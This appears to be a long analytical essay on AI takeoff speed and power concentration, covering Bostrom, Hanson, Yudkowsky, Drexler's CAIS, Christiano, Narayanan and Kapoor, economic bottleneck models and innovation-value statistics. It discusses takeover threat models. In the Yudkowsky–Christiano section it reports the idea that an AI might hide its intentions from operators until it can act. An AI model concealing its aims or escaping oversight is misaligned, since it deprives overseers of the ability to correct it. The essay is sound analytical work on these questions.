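rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

Bostrom called the effort put into improving an AI system "optimization power" and the system's resistance to improvement "recalcitrance". The effort can come from a project's staff, from the outside world and from the AI system itself. Suppose a project has 100 researchers and its system learns to do the work of another 100. If resistance stays the same, the rate of improvement doubles. Once the system does the work of 10,000, the researchers supply only about 1% of the project's effort, and each improvement to the system adds to the effort behind the next one.

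But if resistance rises faster than effort, progress slows however capable the system is. The relation therefore doesn't predict a takeoff without some reason to expect low resistance, and Bostrom gave several. By the time someone writes software as capable as a person, the world may already have enough computing power to run it at great speed or in many copies. The system could also absorb a large part of what people have written as soon as it could understand what it read.

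If the first capable system is cheap to run, its owner could copy it onto every suitable computer and gain a large research staff in a day.

Bostrom then compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between projects. Suppose the second project is six months behind the first. If going from roughly human ability to something far beyond it takes five years, the second project starts its own takeoff while the first is still near the beginning. If it takes two weeks, the first project finishes more than five months before the second begins. The first project might then have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world completely.

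A faster takeoff also makes secrecy easier, since it's not unusual to keep an important discovery private for two weeks but would be extraordinary to keep thousands private for five years. This is the best argument for linking speed to concentration, but it only works if the takeoff is shorter than the gap between competitors. If the leading firms were only a few weeks apart, even a world economy that doubled every month could be too slow.

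### When the last piece arrives

Bostrom also allowed for a jump that needs little self-improvement. If researchers take a long time to find one key insight, they will keep improving everything else in the meantime. Once somebody finds it, the system might go directly from below human ability to far above it.

The usual model for such a jump is the first atomic bomb, which had no yield until its designers had enough fissile material, a way to compress it and a way to trigger the compression at the right moment. Automated research could be similar. If a person has to approve every experiment, a system that plans experiments a hundred times faster still spends most of its time waiting. The program that replaces that person might be a minor advance, but the whole laboratory would suddenly work much faster.

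In other respects AI is unlike a bomb, because it is useful before it is finished. Firms sell half-finished AI all the time, and their customers and rivals see what each version can do. Even with the bomb, people inside the project could follow measures that rose long before the yield did, such as the stock of enriched uranium. A change that is sudden by one measure can be gradual by another, so the people best placed to see it coming are those who know which measure to follow.

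The bomb is also a poor precedent for world domination. The United States had the only atomic weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, which gave it great power but not control of the world. A defender of foom can reply that an AI system helps design the next AI system, while a bomb doesn't help design the next bomb. That is fair, but then a missing component explains only how a project gets a sudden lead. To turn that lead into dominance, the project still needs high returns on reinvestment and some way to keep rivals from copying its work.

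### Whether past growth says anything about a new cause

Hanson is confident that none of this will happen, partly because of the history of growth. He later wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy's shift to doubling every few months or faster will probably take about a decade. He thought that was plenty of time for ordinary software testing to catch systems that had stopped doing what their owners wanted.

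Liron Shapira, who sides with Yudkowsky on AI risk, objected in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that he could not tell when forecasters are allowed to reason from past economic growth. He asked whether a 100-megaton bomb accidentally dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. A sensible person would answer by working out what the explosion would do, and nobody would argue that humanity will survive because economic transitions have always taken longer than a few minutes. If the physics showed that everyone would die, a forecaster would call the bomb a freak event and set the growth model aside. If it showed a long economic slump, he might use the model again. In both cases he would already have used the physics to decide whether the growth trend applies.

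Hanson thinks growth has been steady because nearly every innovation is tiny compared with the world economy, which is why he relies on the trend. To overtake everyone, he argues, one project would need a far larger innovation. It would also have to stop other projects from using that innovation and manage its own enormous growth better than any large organization does now. The system itself would have to be an agent with its own plans, and its aims would have to turn out very different from what its owners had seen in testing.

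Shapira answered that a superintelligent system could build a productive economy from scratch and easily coordinate itself, and that even a system built as a tool would need only a small modification to become an agent. A commenter under the post, evidently Hanson, pointed out that all this describes an AI that has already gone foom, so it can't explain why the owners failed to notice or stop the AI's early growth. Another commenter answered that owners could fail in this way even without a superintelligence, because AI developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic way to stop a training run when a system crossed some limit.

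Hanson also complained that Shapira offered no other way to estimate how fast things would go. That seems right. Shapira believes AI would improve uncontrollably past a critical threshold somewhere around human ability, but his main argument for this is that good planning algorithms probably exist, are probably simple and may be close. That makes a threshold conceivable but doesn't show where it is or how sharp it would be.

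Shapira's objection weakens Hanson's argument about concentration more than his argument about speed. Hanson's growth series measures total output, which can double every month whether one firm or ten thousand produce it. One of the transitions in the series was the arrival of humans, when a single species pulled ahead of all the others. The series is therefore compatible with a local takeoff, and Hanson needs his separate claims about sharing and the size of innovations to rule one out. The two sides have argued over those claims using cases such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero and statistics on innovation in general.

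### The case in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the danger for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that present methods can't reliably give a superhuman AI the aims its makers want, and that a system with other aims would end up killing everyone. They illustrate this with a story in which, as in foom, a single system outwits the rest of the world. But their central argument depends only on an AI having superhuman ability and the wrong aims. It would apply just as well if five companies built such systems in the same year, so evidence that innovation is dispersed would not refute it.

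The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2026 for a very fast takeoff, based on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, by his account, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous problem with a million-dollar prize. He thinks AI improves this quickly wherever a computer can check the answers and the system can practice thousands of times. He thinks AI research is such a field, because a laboratory can test whether a change produces a better model. He adds that AI systems already work about ten times as fast as people and can work around the clock, so an automated researcher could do roughly fifty times as much in a week as a human one.

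The comparison with mathematics works well for small experiments but less well for large ones. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little computing power, but a company may need months and a great many chips to find out whether a new training method works at full scale. Patel's argument also gives no reason to expect one company to have an advantage over its competitors. If AI research is easy to practice and check, several laboratories can train systems to do it.

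In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made the argument much more mainstream in the field with *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They concentrate on software because a company can use a better system for research almost immediately, but usually has to wait years for factories to produce better chips.

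Copying is central to their argument. The research organization GovAI, in its summary of the paper, notes that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and that copies of AI systems running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions. The estimate behind this is simple:

1. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write.
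2. In one test of research ability, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. The uncertainty is about a factor of ten in each direction, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate assumes that systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems. It also counts capacity that the company presumably needs for its customers. Even the low end is far larger than a staff of thousands, but 2 million researchers sharing the same chips for their experiments would not make progress a thousand times faster.

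Chan and colleagues take several such limits seriously: ideas may get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more. They find the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but consistent with an explosion. In one of their calculations, which leaves out every bottleneck except diminishing returns, AI progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

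This is a claim about speed, and Hanson's scenario is also very fast. Chan and colleagues say only that power could become concentrated. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, or a group with secret access to the best systems might use them against existing institutions. They add that the spread of technology could help keep any one actor from getting too powerful, and cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months.

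If progress became ten times faster, a gap of four months would contain more than three years of progress at today's pace. Competitors slightly behind in time could then be far behind in ability. Whether this gives anyone a decisive lead depends on how soon competitors also speed up and whether the leader's discoveries keep leaking out as quickly as they do now. A leader might release less once its systems did most of the research, since it would gain more by using them than by selling them. Hanson imagined this situation in 2008 with UberTool, and it would be a better reason to expect a local takeoff than fast progress alone.

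## Other accounts of gradual AI change

People can reject foom without accepting Hanson's account of what would happen instead. The engineer Eric Drexler expects AI to arrive as many specialized services, which together might still improve explosively. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects growth to speed up over several years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to take decades because people and institutions adapt slowly. Each account disagrees with Hanson's on a different point, so evidence against one may not count against the others.

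### General ability from many services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected to the habit of picturing superintelligence as a single mind with its own goals, and proposed a model he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as an AI system that does one limited job with limited time and resources. In Drexler's main example, a translation system might know more chemistry, history and engineering than any person, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and its task would then be finished.

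A fixed set of services would leave gaps, and Drexler fills them with the service of creating new services. Suppose an architect wants software that checks building plans against a new fire code:

1. One service works out what she wants and asks about anything unclear.
2. Another suggests designs, which may combine existing services or call for a newly trained system.
3. Others build the checker and test it.
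4. Once she is using it, still others monitor its work, assess her feedback and prepare the next version.

No single system in this chain needs to do everything, but together the systems can eventually supply any service people ask for. Drexler argues that this amounts to general intelligence.

The model also separates learning a task from doing it. A person uses the same brain to learn to drive and to drive. Developers of self-driving cars can instead collect experience from a whole fleet, perhaps millions of miles a day, train a better driving system centrally and send the finished version to every car. The cars don't need to be able to redesign themselves, and engineers can test the system thoroughly before release because it won't change on the road.

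Developers can likewise automate the tasks of AI research, such as searching for better network designs, one at a time. Better AI then speeds up the research that produces better AI, though no system modifies itself. Peter McCluskey, a reviewer whom Hanson quotes, compared this with Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, where Drexler had similarly removed the need for self-copying by replacing the idea of tiny self-copying robots with factories that build things with atomic precision.

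Drexler accepts that there could be an intelligence explosion, and even calls automated research the most direct path to one, but he denies that it needs a self-improving agent at its center. Hanson rejects foom because he thinks innovations are small and many organizations share them. Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), needs neither assumption. One company could own all the research services, keep them private and get far ahead of everyone else without building an agent with its own goals. CAIS is therefore a reason to doubt that an AI would take over on its own initiative, but it offers little evidence about whether the AI's owners could.

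### Lumpy tasks and lumpy innovations

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson noted that Drexler's argument resembles his own but concerns lumpy tasks rather than lumpy innovations. Tasks are lumpy if one system has to do a wide range of them because splitting them up would be very inefficient. A general model improved through thousands of small changes can do a wide range of tasks without any large innovation, while a sudden breakthrough in weather forecasting would be a large innovation with a narrow use. Foom requires both kinds of lumpiness, because it needs an advance big enough to leave rivals behind and a system with enough scope to exploit it.

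To judge how large the lumps of tasks would be, Hanson turned to research on why firms make some things and buy others. A restaurant cooks its own food but buys its electricity. The cooking has to fit the menu, the staff and the evening's orders, which would be hard to specify in a contract with an outside supplier. Electricity is the same for everyone and easy to measure. In general, firms do better to make things themselves when those things need close coordination with the firm's central decisions or are hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson says this is why most scholars don't share Marx and Engels's expectation that unregulated firms would become huge, and he thinks people who expect one AI system to do everything are making a similar mistake.

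He adds that anyone who fears very large AI firms should first look at the policies that already favor large technology firms, such as incentives to pool patents, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes on trade between firms but not within them.

The analogy is a good reason to expect some limit on the scope of AI systems, but it doesn't show where the limit is. Much of the cost of buying comes from bargaining and mistrust between people. Two programs with the same owner don't need to bargain, so the owner can join or split their tasks however works best. Drexler's critics thought joining them would usually work best.

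### Whether one system would outperform many

Shah bases his objection on the history of machine learning. Engineers used to divide a problem such as recognizing a face into steps and design a component for each one. They got better results when they trained a single system to go from the image to the answer, which researchers call end-to-end training. Shah agreed that services would come first, since structured systems are available sooner and need less computing power. But once developers could build a single general agent, he expected it to outperform the services at most tasks.

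Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, described a dilemma: it is hard to make sure that very powerful services are each safe, but it is also hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a single agent. He used the essay he was writing as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on much of what he knew. He couldn't see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays.

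Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it is cheaper to put them in one system, especially one that learns new tasks quickly without retraining. Someone or something also has to combine the services. A program that did this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, the abilities Drexler hoped to avoid putting in one system.

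Competition could also remove the people who supervise the services. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep paying her. The systems might then merge into a single system with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. McCluskey had a milder version of the worry. If people insist on checking each step of a search for a cancer cure, the cure might arrive hours or months later than if a single agent did the work, and somebody may not want to wait.

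Drexler expected people to have time to use AI services to build defenses before anyone built a dangerous agent. In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why nobody would assemble such an agent from the services as soon as they existed. He added that even a bounded planning service might answer a request to cure cancer with a plan that caused human extinction. Shah replied that the danger would then be in the plan, where people could find it more easily than in the system's own motives, though he admitted he couldn't really say why this would make it easier to fix. But Dai's scenario already allowed for someone in a hurry to remove the step in which people read the plan.

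Hanson was impatient with the critics, who he thought had dismissed everything businesses and programmers have learned about large systems. He believed beginners always overestimate how easy it is to build big software without much internal structure. Even the best machine learning systems of the time had a lot of structure, he wrote, and systems with a much wider scope would need more.

Large language models have since settled part of this dispute in the critics' favor. They are foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. Four years after his report, Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that he had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, whereas a single language model can translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that general agents may be easier to build than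 he had thought, and that people will probably build them. He still saw no good argument that one powerful agent is worth more than an equally capable group of task-focused ones. He also noted that developers keep specializing general models through extra training and instructions, because this makes them cheaper and more reliable.

An example with invented numbers shows why the general models won. Suppose it costs 10 billion dollars to train a general model and 1 million to adapt it to each job, while training a specialized system from scratch costs 100 million per job. The general model is cheaper once there are more than about a hundred jobs to automate. After that, another thousand jobs cost 1 billion dollars instead of 100 billion. Automation could then spread to many occupations quickly, rather than reaching them slowly in order of difficulty.

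This affects Hanson's scenario even if nothing like foom happens. He expects a failure of control to hurt mainly the people who relied on the failed system. But if the software that inspects bridges, approves loans and manages warehouses is all adapted from one model, a flaw in that model could appear in all of it at once, even though each product is specialized.

### A slow takeoff that is still very fast

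In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one where world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

The word "slow" is misleading here. AI Impacts notes that Bostrom used it for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, and "fast" for those lasting minutes to days. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, roughly four times the present rate. If each doubling then took half as long as the one before, the next two would take two years and one year. Less than a year after that, a doubling would take three weeks, which is shorter than Hanson's guess of a month.

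*A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labor and AI output triples every year. In the table, human output stays at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

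Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. It then doubles again in the fifth year, so this only just counts as a slow takeoff. A government looking at the figures at the end of year 1 would see nothing unusual, but four years later annual growth would be 100 percent. If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have grown by about 12 percent in the previous four years, so Christiano would call the takeoff fast.

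Hanson's forecast might be fast by Christiano's standard. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson wrote that output could be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change in trend. If growth accelerated steadily during and after those three years, output would rise by about 64 percent, rather than double, in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Hanson would still consider this gradual in the sense he cares about, because the gains would be spread over many organizations. Christiano's definition covers only the timing of growth, so growth could meet it even if a single company caused all of it.

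Hanson reasons from the record of past growth and innovation, while Christiano relies mostly on two premises about AI development, that someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one, and that the slightly worse one would already change the world almost as much. Christiano still considers the problem of control urgent, partly because people might gradually lose influence over an economy that AI systems run. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gives a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

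Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay after Yudkowsky had gone through it passage by passage. Yudkowsky granted that a technology always has some earlier, worse version, but he denied that the earlier version has nearly the same effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not airplanes that flew 80 percent slower. He could think of no cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He added that an AI might have strategic reasons to hold back, waiting while it could hide only 95 percent of its intentions from its operators and acting once it could hide all of them.

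Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which Hanson had rejected because chimpanzees can't copy human innovations. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every version of an AI system useful, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that a modest addition to a brain that had evolved for chimpanzee life still produced abilities that extend to nuclear engineering, and that AI developers might come across something similar, whatever they were trying to do.

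Christiano is right that developers have a strong reason to find uses for weak systems. Companies sell AI at every level of ability, an incentive that had no equivalent in chimpanzee evolution. But his definition requires people to use the weaker systems widely enough to double world output, and Yudkowsky doubted that regulators would let them. He wrote that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval and production take most of the time. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

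If he is right about the regulators, slow adoption makes a fast takeoff more likely. Weaker systems would add little to economic growth while laboratories kept improving them, and the first system to get around the obstacles would arrive in an economy that had hardly changed.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor find slow adoption much more reassuring. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal although both transformed society. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into stages:

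- **Invention** produces a new method or capability, such as large language models.
- **Innovation** turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in.
- **Early adoption** begins when individuals use the product, for example to make simple apps.
- **Adaptation** comes when people change how they do things to take advantage of it. The slides give extreme personalization of software as an example.

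The first stage can go as fast as a laboratory can work, but the later ones depend on customers, managers, lawmakers and habits. Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and says that tests of a model don't show whether a product based on it is useful. A model that answers 95 percent of legal questions correctly may score very well on a test, but a law firm using it still has to find the wrong 5 percent before those answers reach a client.

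Electricity is the classic example of slow adaptation. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

*Lab vs. Life* contrasts this account with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect research and real use to advance together, because developers learn from what happens when people use their products. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Societies would therefore have many chances to intervene, even if AI systems began to improve themselves.

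Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Hanson that change will be dispersed and that experience with earlier technologies is a good guide to it, but they disagree with him about its speed. In Hanson's scenario the economy doubles every month, so it would grow as much in two years as ours would in several centuries at its present rate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a single technology to take decades to spread. Hanson assumes that most social processes would speed up along with the economy, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor in effect assume that they would continue at a human pace.

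Both can be right about different periods. While people run the firms, courts and ministries, a firm that wants to use AI has to wait for people to learn, agree and take responsibility. Once software does nearly all the work, as Hanson stipulates, it can also do much of the adapting. Change may not require existing firms to adapt, because a new company that starts with AI workers has no old procedures to change and can take customers from companies that do. This would take much longer in some industries than in others. Anyone can start an online advertising agency, but a new hospital needs a license and patients who trust it.

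The claim that risks arise at deployment has a larger gap, because AI companies also use AI themselves. A company can put a new model to work on its own research the day the model is ready, without persuading customers or waiting for laws to change. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would not delay this. A system with internet access can also cause harm during testing, before anyone sells it.

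The guide says that many limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, outside the systems themselves, which is partly a recommendation. Drexler's report likewise describes both how developers build AI and how they would be wise to build it. The recommendation to keep limits on AI may be good, but it isn't evidence that companies and governments will follow it.

### Weak links

Even instant adoption might not make the economy grow fast. The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that tasks that improve slowly hold back the whole economy, however much the other tasks improve. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), accelerating growth in their model makes output only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would otherwise be, and a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100.

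In their model, either machines or people can do a given task:

output of a task = (productivity of capital × capital) + (productivity of labor × labor)

Within a task, then, a cheap machine can simply replace a person. But one task can't easily replace another. An airline with unlimited booking software and no pilots doesn't carry any passengers. Economists usually represent this with a formula such as

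Y = (sum of w × X^(−b))^(−1/b)

Y is total output, X is the output of each task and w is the task's weight. The number b is above zero and measures how tight the bottlenecks are. If b is very large, the scarcest task determines total output. If b is close to zero, more output from one task makes up fairly well for a shortage in another.

Suppose software becomes free and unlimited. Its X goes to infinity, so its term in the sum goes to zero, while the other terms stay the same. If s is the share of spending that used to go on software, total output is multiplied by

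(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1/b)

With a share of 2 percent and b equal to 1, this is 1 ÷ 0.98, or a gain of about 2 percent. If the people and machines that used to produce software move to other tasks, output rises by roughly another 2 percent. So an infinite supply of software gives the economy a one-time gain of about 4 percent. The table gives the multiples for larger shares and other values of b, excluding the gain from moving people and machines.

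| Share of the economy that becomes free | Tight bottlenecks (b = 4) | Moderate (b = 1) | Loose (b = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 50 percent | 1.19 | 2 | 16 |
| 90 percent | 1.78 | 10 | 10,000 |

The gains in the top row are small whatever the value of b, so free software alone probably won't produce huge growth. In the lower rows, the result depends almost entirely on b. Economists have to estimate b from historical data, which include no case of half the economy being automated for free.

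*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* calls the model a reasonable way to measure how much past growth came from automation, but objects that nothing in it is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago. For example, the model has a single stock of ideas, Q, which grows according to

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

R is research spending, q is a constant, and the exponents λ and φ measure how much research effort and existing knowledge contribute. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to more than forty years of data. But AI may change the exponents themselves, by making old results easier to find and combine (a higher φ) or by pointing researchers toward better experiments (a higher λ). The model also puts AI ideas and all other ideas in the same stock, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up AI research in particular.

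In the model, each new idea also improves every task in a fixed pattern. In practice, inventors can make the most money by easing a bottleneck, so research should move toward it. The same reply suggests adding digital workers as a third term in the formula for each task. Their number would grow with investment instead of the human population, which would reduce the model's main drag on growth. The reply acknowledges that these extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

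That admission matters because a list of missing features doesn't show how much difference they would make. Adding digital workers would also change the model less than it seems, since the model already lets capital replace people within a task. The main question is how long the last tasks would take to automate. Hanson doesn't have to answer it because his scenario begins after software has taken over almost all jobs. At that point, human labor no longer limits growth, which depends instead on things like energy, materials and the time it takes to build a factory. Jones and Tonetti's argument is mostly about how long it would take to reach that point.

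### Measuring adoption

Software development is a good test of claims about slow adoption, because AI is already very good at some parts of it and the stages are easy to count. Suppose a team takes ten weeks to release a new version of its product: four weeks to write the code and six to decide what to build, review the code, test it and prepare customers for the change. If AI makes the writing four times as fast, the release takes seven weeks, and the number of releases per year rises by only 43 percent. If customers want new features no faster than before, their use of the product may not change at all.

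A measure from early in this process will therefore make AI look more powerful than one from the end, even though both are accurate. Surveys of firms have the same problem, because a firm that bought a few subscriptions last month and one that has rebuilt its whole claims department around AI can both truthfully report that they use it. To test Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers would have to ask firms separately whether they use AI, have reorganized work around it, and produce more as a result.

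A delay between the first of these and the last wouldn't by itself prove them right, since weak links or a technology that is still improving would also produce one. A better test is whether the delay gets shorter with each generation of models. If the six weeks of deciding, reviewing and testing shrink as AI gets better at those tasks, adoption was slow mainly because the technology was incomplete. If they stay at six weeks even though AI can do the work, the cause is more likely law, trust or habit, which better models won't remove.

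## How concentrated innovation is, in time and across organizations

Hanson expects AI progress to spread over many organizations because he thinks innovation in general comes in small pieces. In his 2018 post on AI's lumpiness, he wrote that a vast literature clearly shows that most of the value usually lies in many small innovations. To test this, researchers have mostly measured an innovation's size by the money it earns, the number of later works that cite it, or how far a new machine beats the earlier trend. The answer depends a good deal on which measure they use.

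### What inventions earn

Money is the most direct measure, but owners rarely publish what their patents bring in. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10 percent took between 48 and 93 percent of the total return. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, give the figures for each set:

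| Source of returns | Number of cases | Share of the top 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| German patents | 772 | 88% |
| German patents on inventions from the US | 222 | 81–85% |
| Harvard patent royalties | 118 | 84% |
| Patent royalties at six universities | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% |
| Venture investments in startups, two sets | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% |
| Technology companies after their stock market launch | 110 | 62% |
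| New drugs of the 1970s and early 1980s | 98 and 66 | 55% and 48% |

The most valuable tenth of the German patents holds 88 percent of the total value. If all innovations were about equally valuable, it would hold about 10 percent. Hanson's claim, taken literally, is therefore wrong about patents.

It may still be right about innovation as a whole. The German sample contains only patents whose owners thought them worth 18 years of renewal fees, and no patent data include the small adjustments that a factory or software team makes every week. The unit counted also matters. Drugs look less skewed than patents, partly because several patents often protect one drug. A study that counted whole products would find less concentration than one that counted each patented part.

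*Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reports lower figures from a 1986 study by the economist Ariel Pakes, in which the top tenth of patents held 69 percent of the value in France, 56 percent in the UK and 47 percent in Germany. Pakes inferred value from renewals, since an owner stops paying the renewal fee once a patent is worth less than it costs to keep. This method works well for low-value patents but reveals little about the most valuable ones, because the owner pays the same fee whether a patent is worth a hundred thousand dollars or a hundred million.

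The risk of failure can't explain such uneven rewards by itself. In data from 16 corporations, 57 percent of research projects met their technical goals, 65 percent of those reached the market, and 74 percent of those made an adequate profit, so only 27 percent succeeded at all three stages. But when Scherer and colleagues simulated projects with these odds and equal potential profits, the top tenth of projects earned only 24 percent of the profits.

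Chance gains that multiply can concentrate value in a few companies. The technology companies' share prices rose and fell by nearly random percentages each month, so a few companies that had many good months ended up worth far more than the rest. An investor who put 1,000 dollars into each of the 110 companies would have had 534,580 dollars by the end of 1995. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, would have accounted for 39 percent of that. The researchers' first search missed Microsoft, where 1,000 dollars would have grown to 129,958 dollars, enough to raise the total by almost a quarter.

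### When a few hold most of the value but none dominates

Random percentage gains tend to produce a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Scherer and colleagues found that this curve fits most of their data best. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, the share of total value held by the top fraction p is

share = Φ(σ − z)

Here z is how many standard deviations above the mean the top fraction begins, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. The top 1 percent begins at z = 2.33. With σ = 1.14, its share is Φ(−1.19), or about 12 percent.

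| Share of total value | σ = 1.14 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 percent | 44% | 76% |
| Top 1 percent | 12% | 37% |
| Largest of 100 innovations, typically | 9% | about 20% |
| Largest of 10,000 innovations, typically | 0.4% | 3% |

In a sector with 10,000 innovations and σ = 2, the best hundred account for more than a third of the value, but a firm that makes the best one gets only about 3 percent. The patent figures are therefore compatible with Hanson's view that no single advance puts its owner ahead of everyone else. But if AI needed only a hundred separate advances, one of them could easily be worth a fifth of the total.

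The lognormal curve may also understate the most valuable innovations. Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agree that the distributions look lognormal overall, but argue that very large innovations are more common than that curve allows. At the top end they use a power law:

number of innovations worth at least V = k × V^(−a)

The constant k sets the scale, and a, the tail index, measures how quickly large values become rare. If a is 4, innovations at least ten times as valuable are 10,000 times rarer. If a is 0.6, they are only four times rarer, so the few largest innovations are worth more in total than the many small ones. Silverberg and Verspagen estimated a at about 3 to 5 for patent citations but only 0.6 to 1 for financial returns.

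Below 1, the average has no stable value, because eventually a new innovation is worth more than all the earlier ones combined. At 0.6, the total value is on average about 2.5 times that of the largest innovation, however many innovations there are. One winner would then routinely hold roughly two fifths of the value, and a local takeoff would be much easier to imagine.

A few hundred patents are too few to show whether the power law continues far beyond the most valuable one observed. It has to stop somewhere, since no invention can be worth more than the economy that uses it. Fairly steady economic growth is some evidence that the power law stops early. If single innovations regularly outweighed all the others, output should fluctuate far more than it does, although slow adoption would smooth out some of the jumps.

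### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any records of human games. Yudkowsky offered it as evidence of lumpiness, because it had improved very quickly and played better without human knowledge of Go. He argued that a system could therefore produce something like foom without improving itself.

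Hanson replied that one large AI advance shouldn't much change estimates of how the sizes of AI advances are distributed, just as one unusually large earthquake shouldn't much change such estimates for earthquakes. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. He later told AI Impacts that AlphaGo looked out of line with smooth progress shared equally by all teams, but not with the uneven progress of the previous 70 years of computing. He compared it with the record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps are a small part of the total improvement.

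The earthquake comparison works because seismologists have long records. Suppose a jump like AlphaGo Zero happens once in twenty years if Hanson is right and once in five if Yudkowsky is. One such jump in a given year would favor Yudkowsky by about four to one, and another the next year would raise the ratio to about sixteen to one. Hanson could dismiss the first jump only if both views predicted about the same rate, or if he already had very good evidence for his own view. AI has a much shorter record than earthquakes, and nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a jump of this size.

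AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence about concentration across organizations. DeepMind published its method, and by the following year Facebook researchers and a group of volunteers had each built strong Go programs on the same design. The program could only play Go, so it gave DeepMind no advantage in other kinds of work.

### Hanson's citation test

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's theory seemed impossible to refute before the world ended. Hanson responded with a test, which he expected to show that progress in machine learning is not unusually lumpy. Bigger advances should attract more citations, so if progress were unusually lumpy, a few papers should have an unusually large share of the field's citations.

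The test relies on a pattern in citations that holds across the sciences. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. An aerospace engineering paper with 20 citations scores 3.5, while a developmental biology paper with 100 scores 2.6, because biologists cite each other much more. After this adjustment, the distributions for different fields nearly coincided and were close to a lognormal with σ² = 1.3, which gives the σ of 1.14 in the table above.

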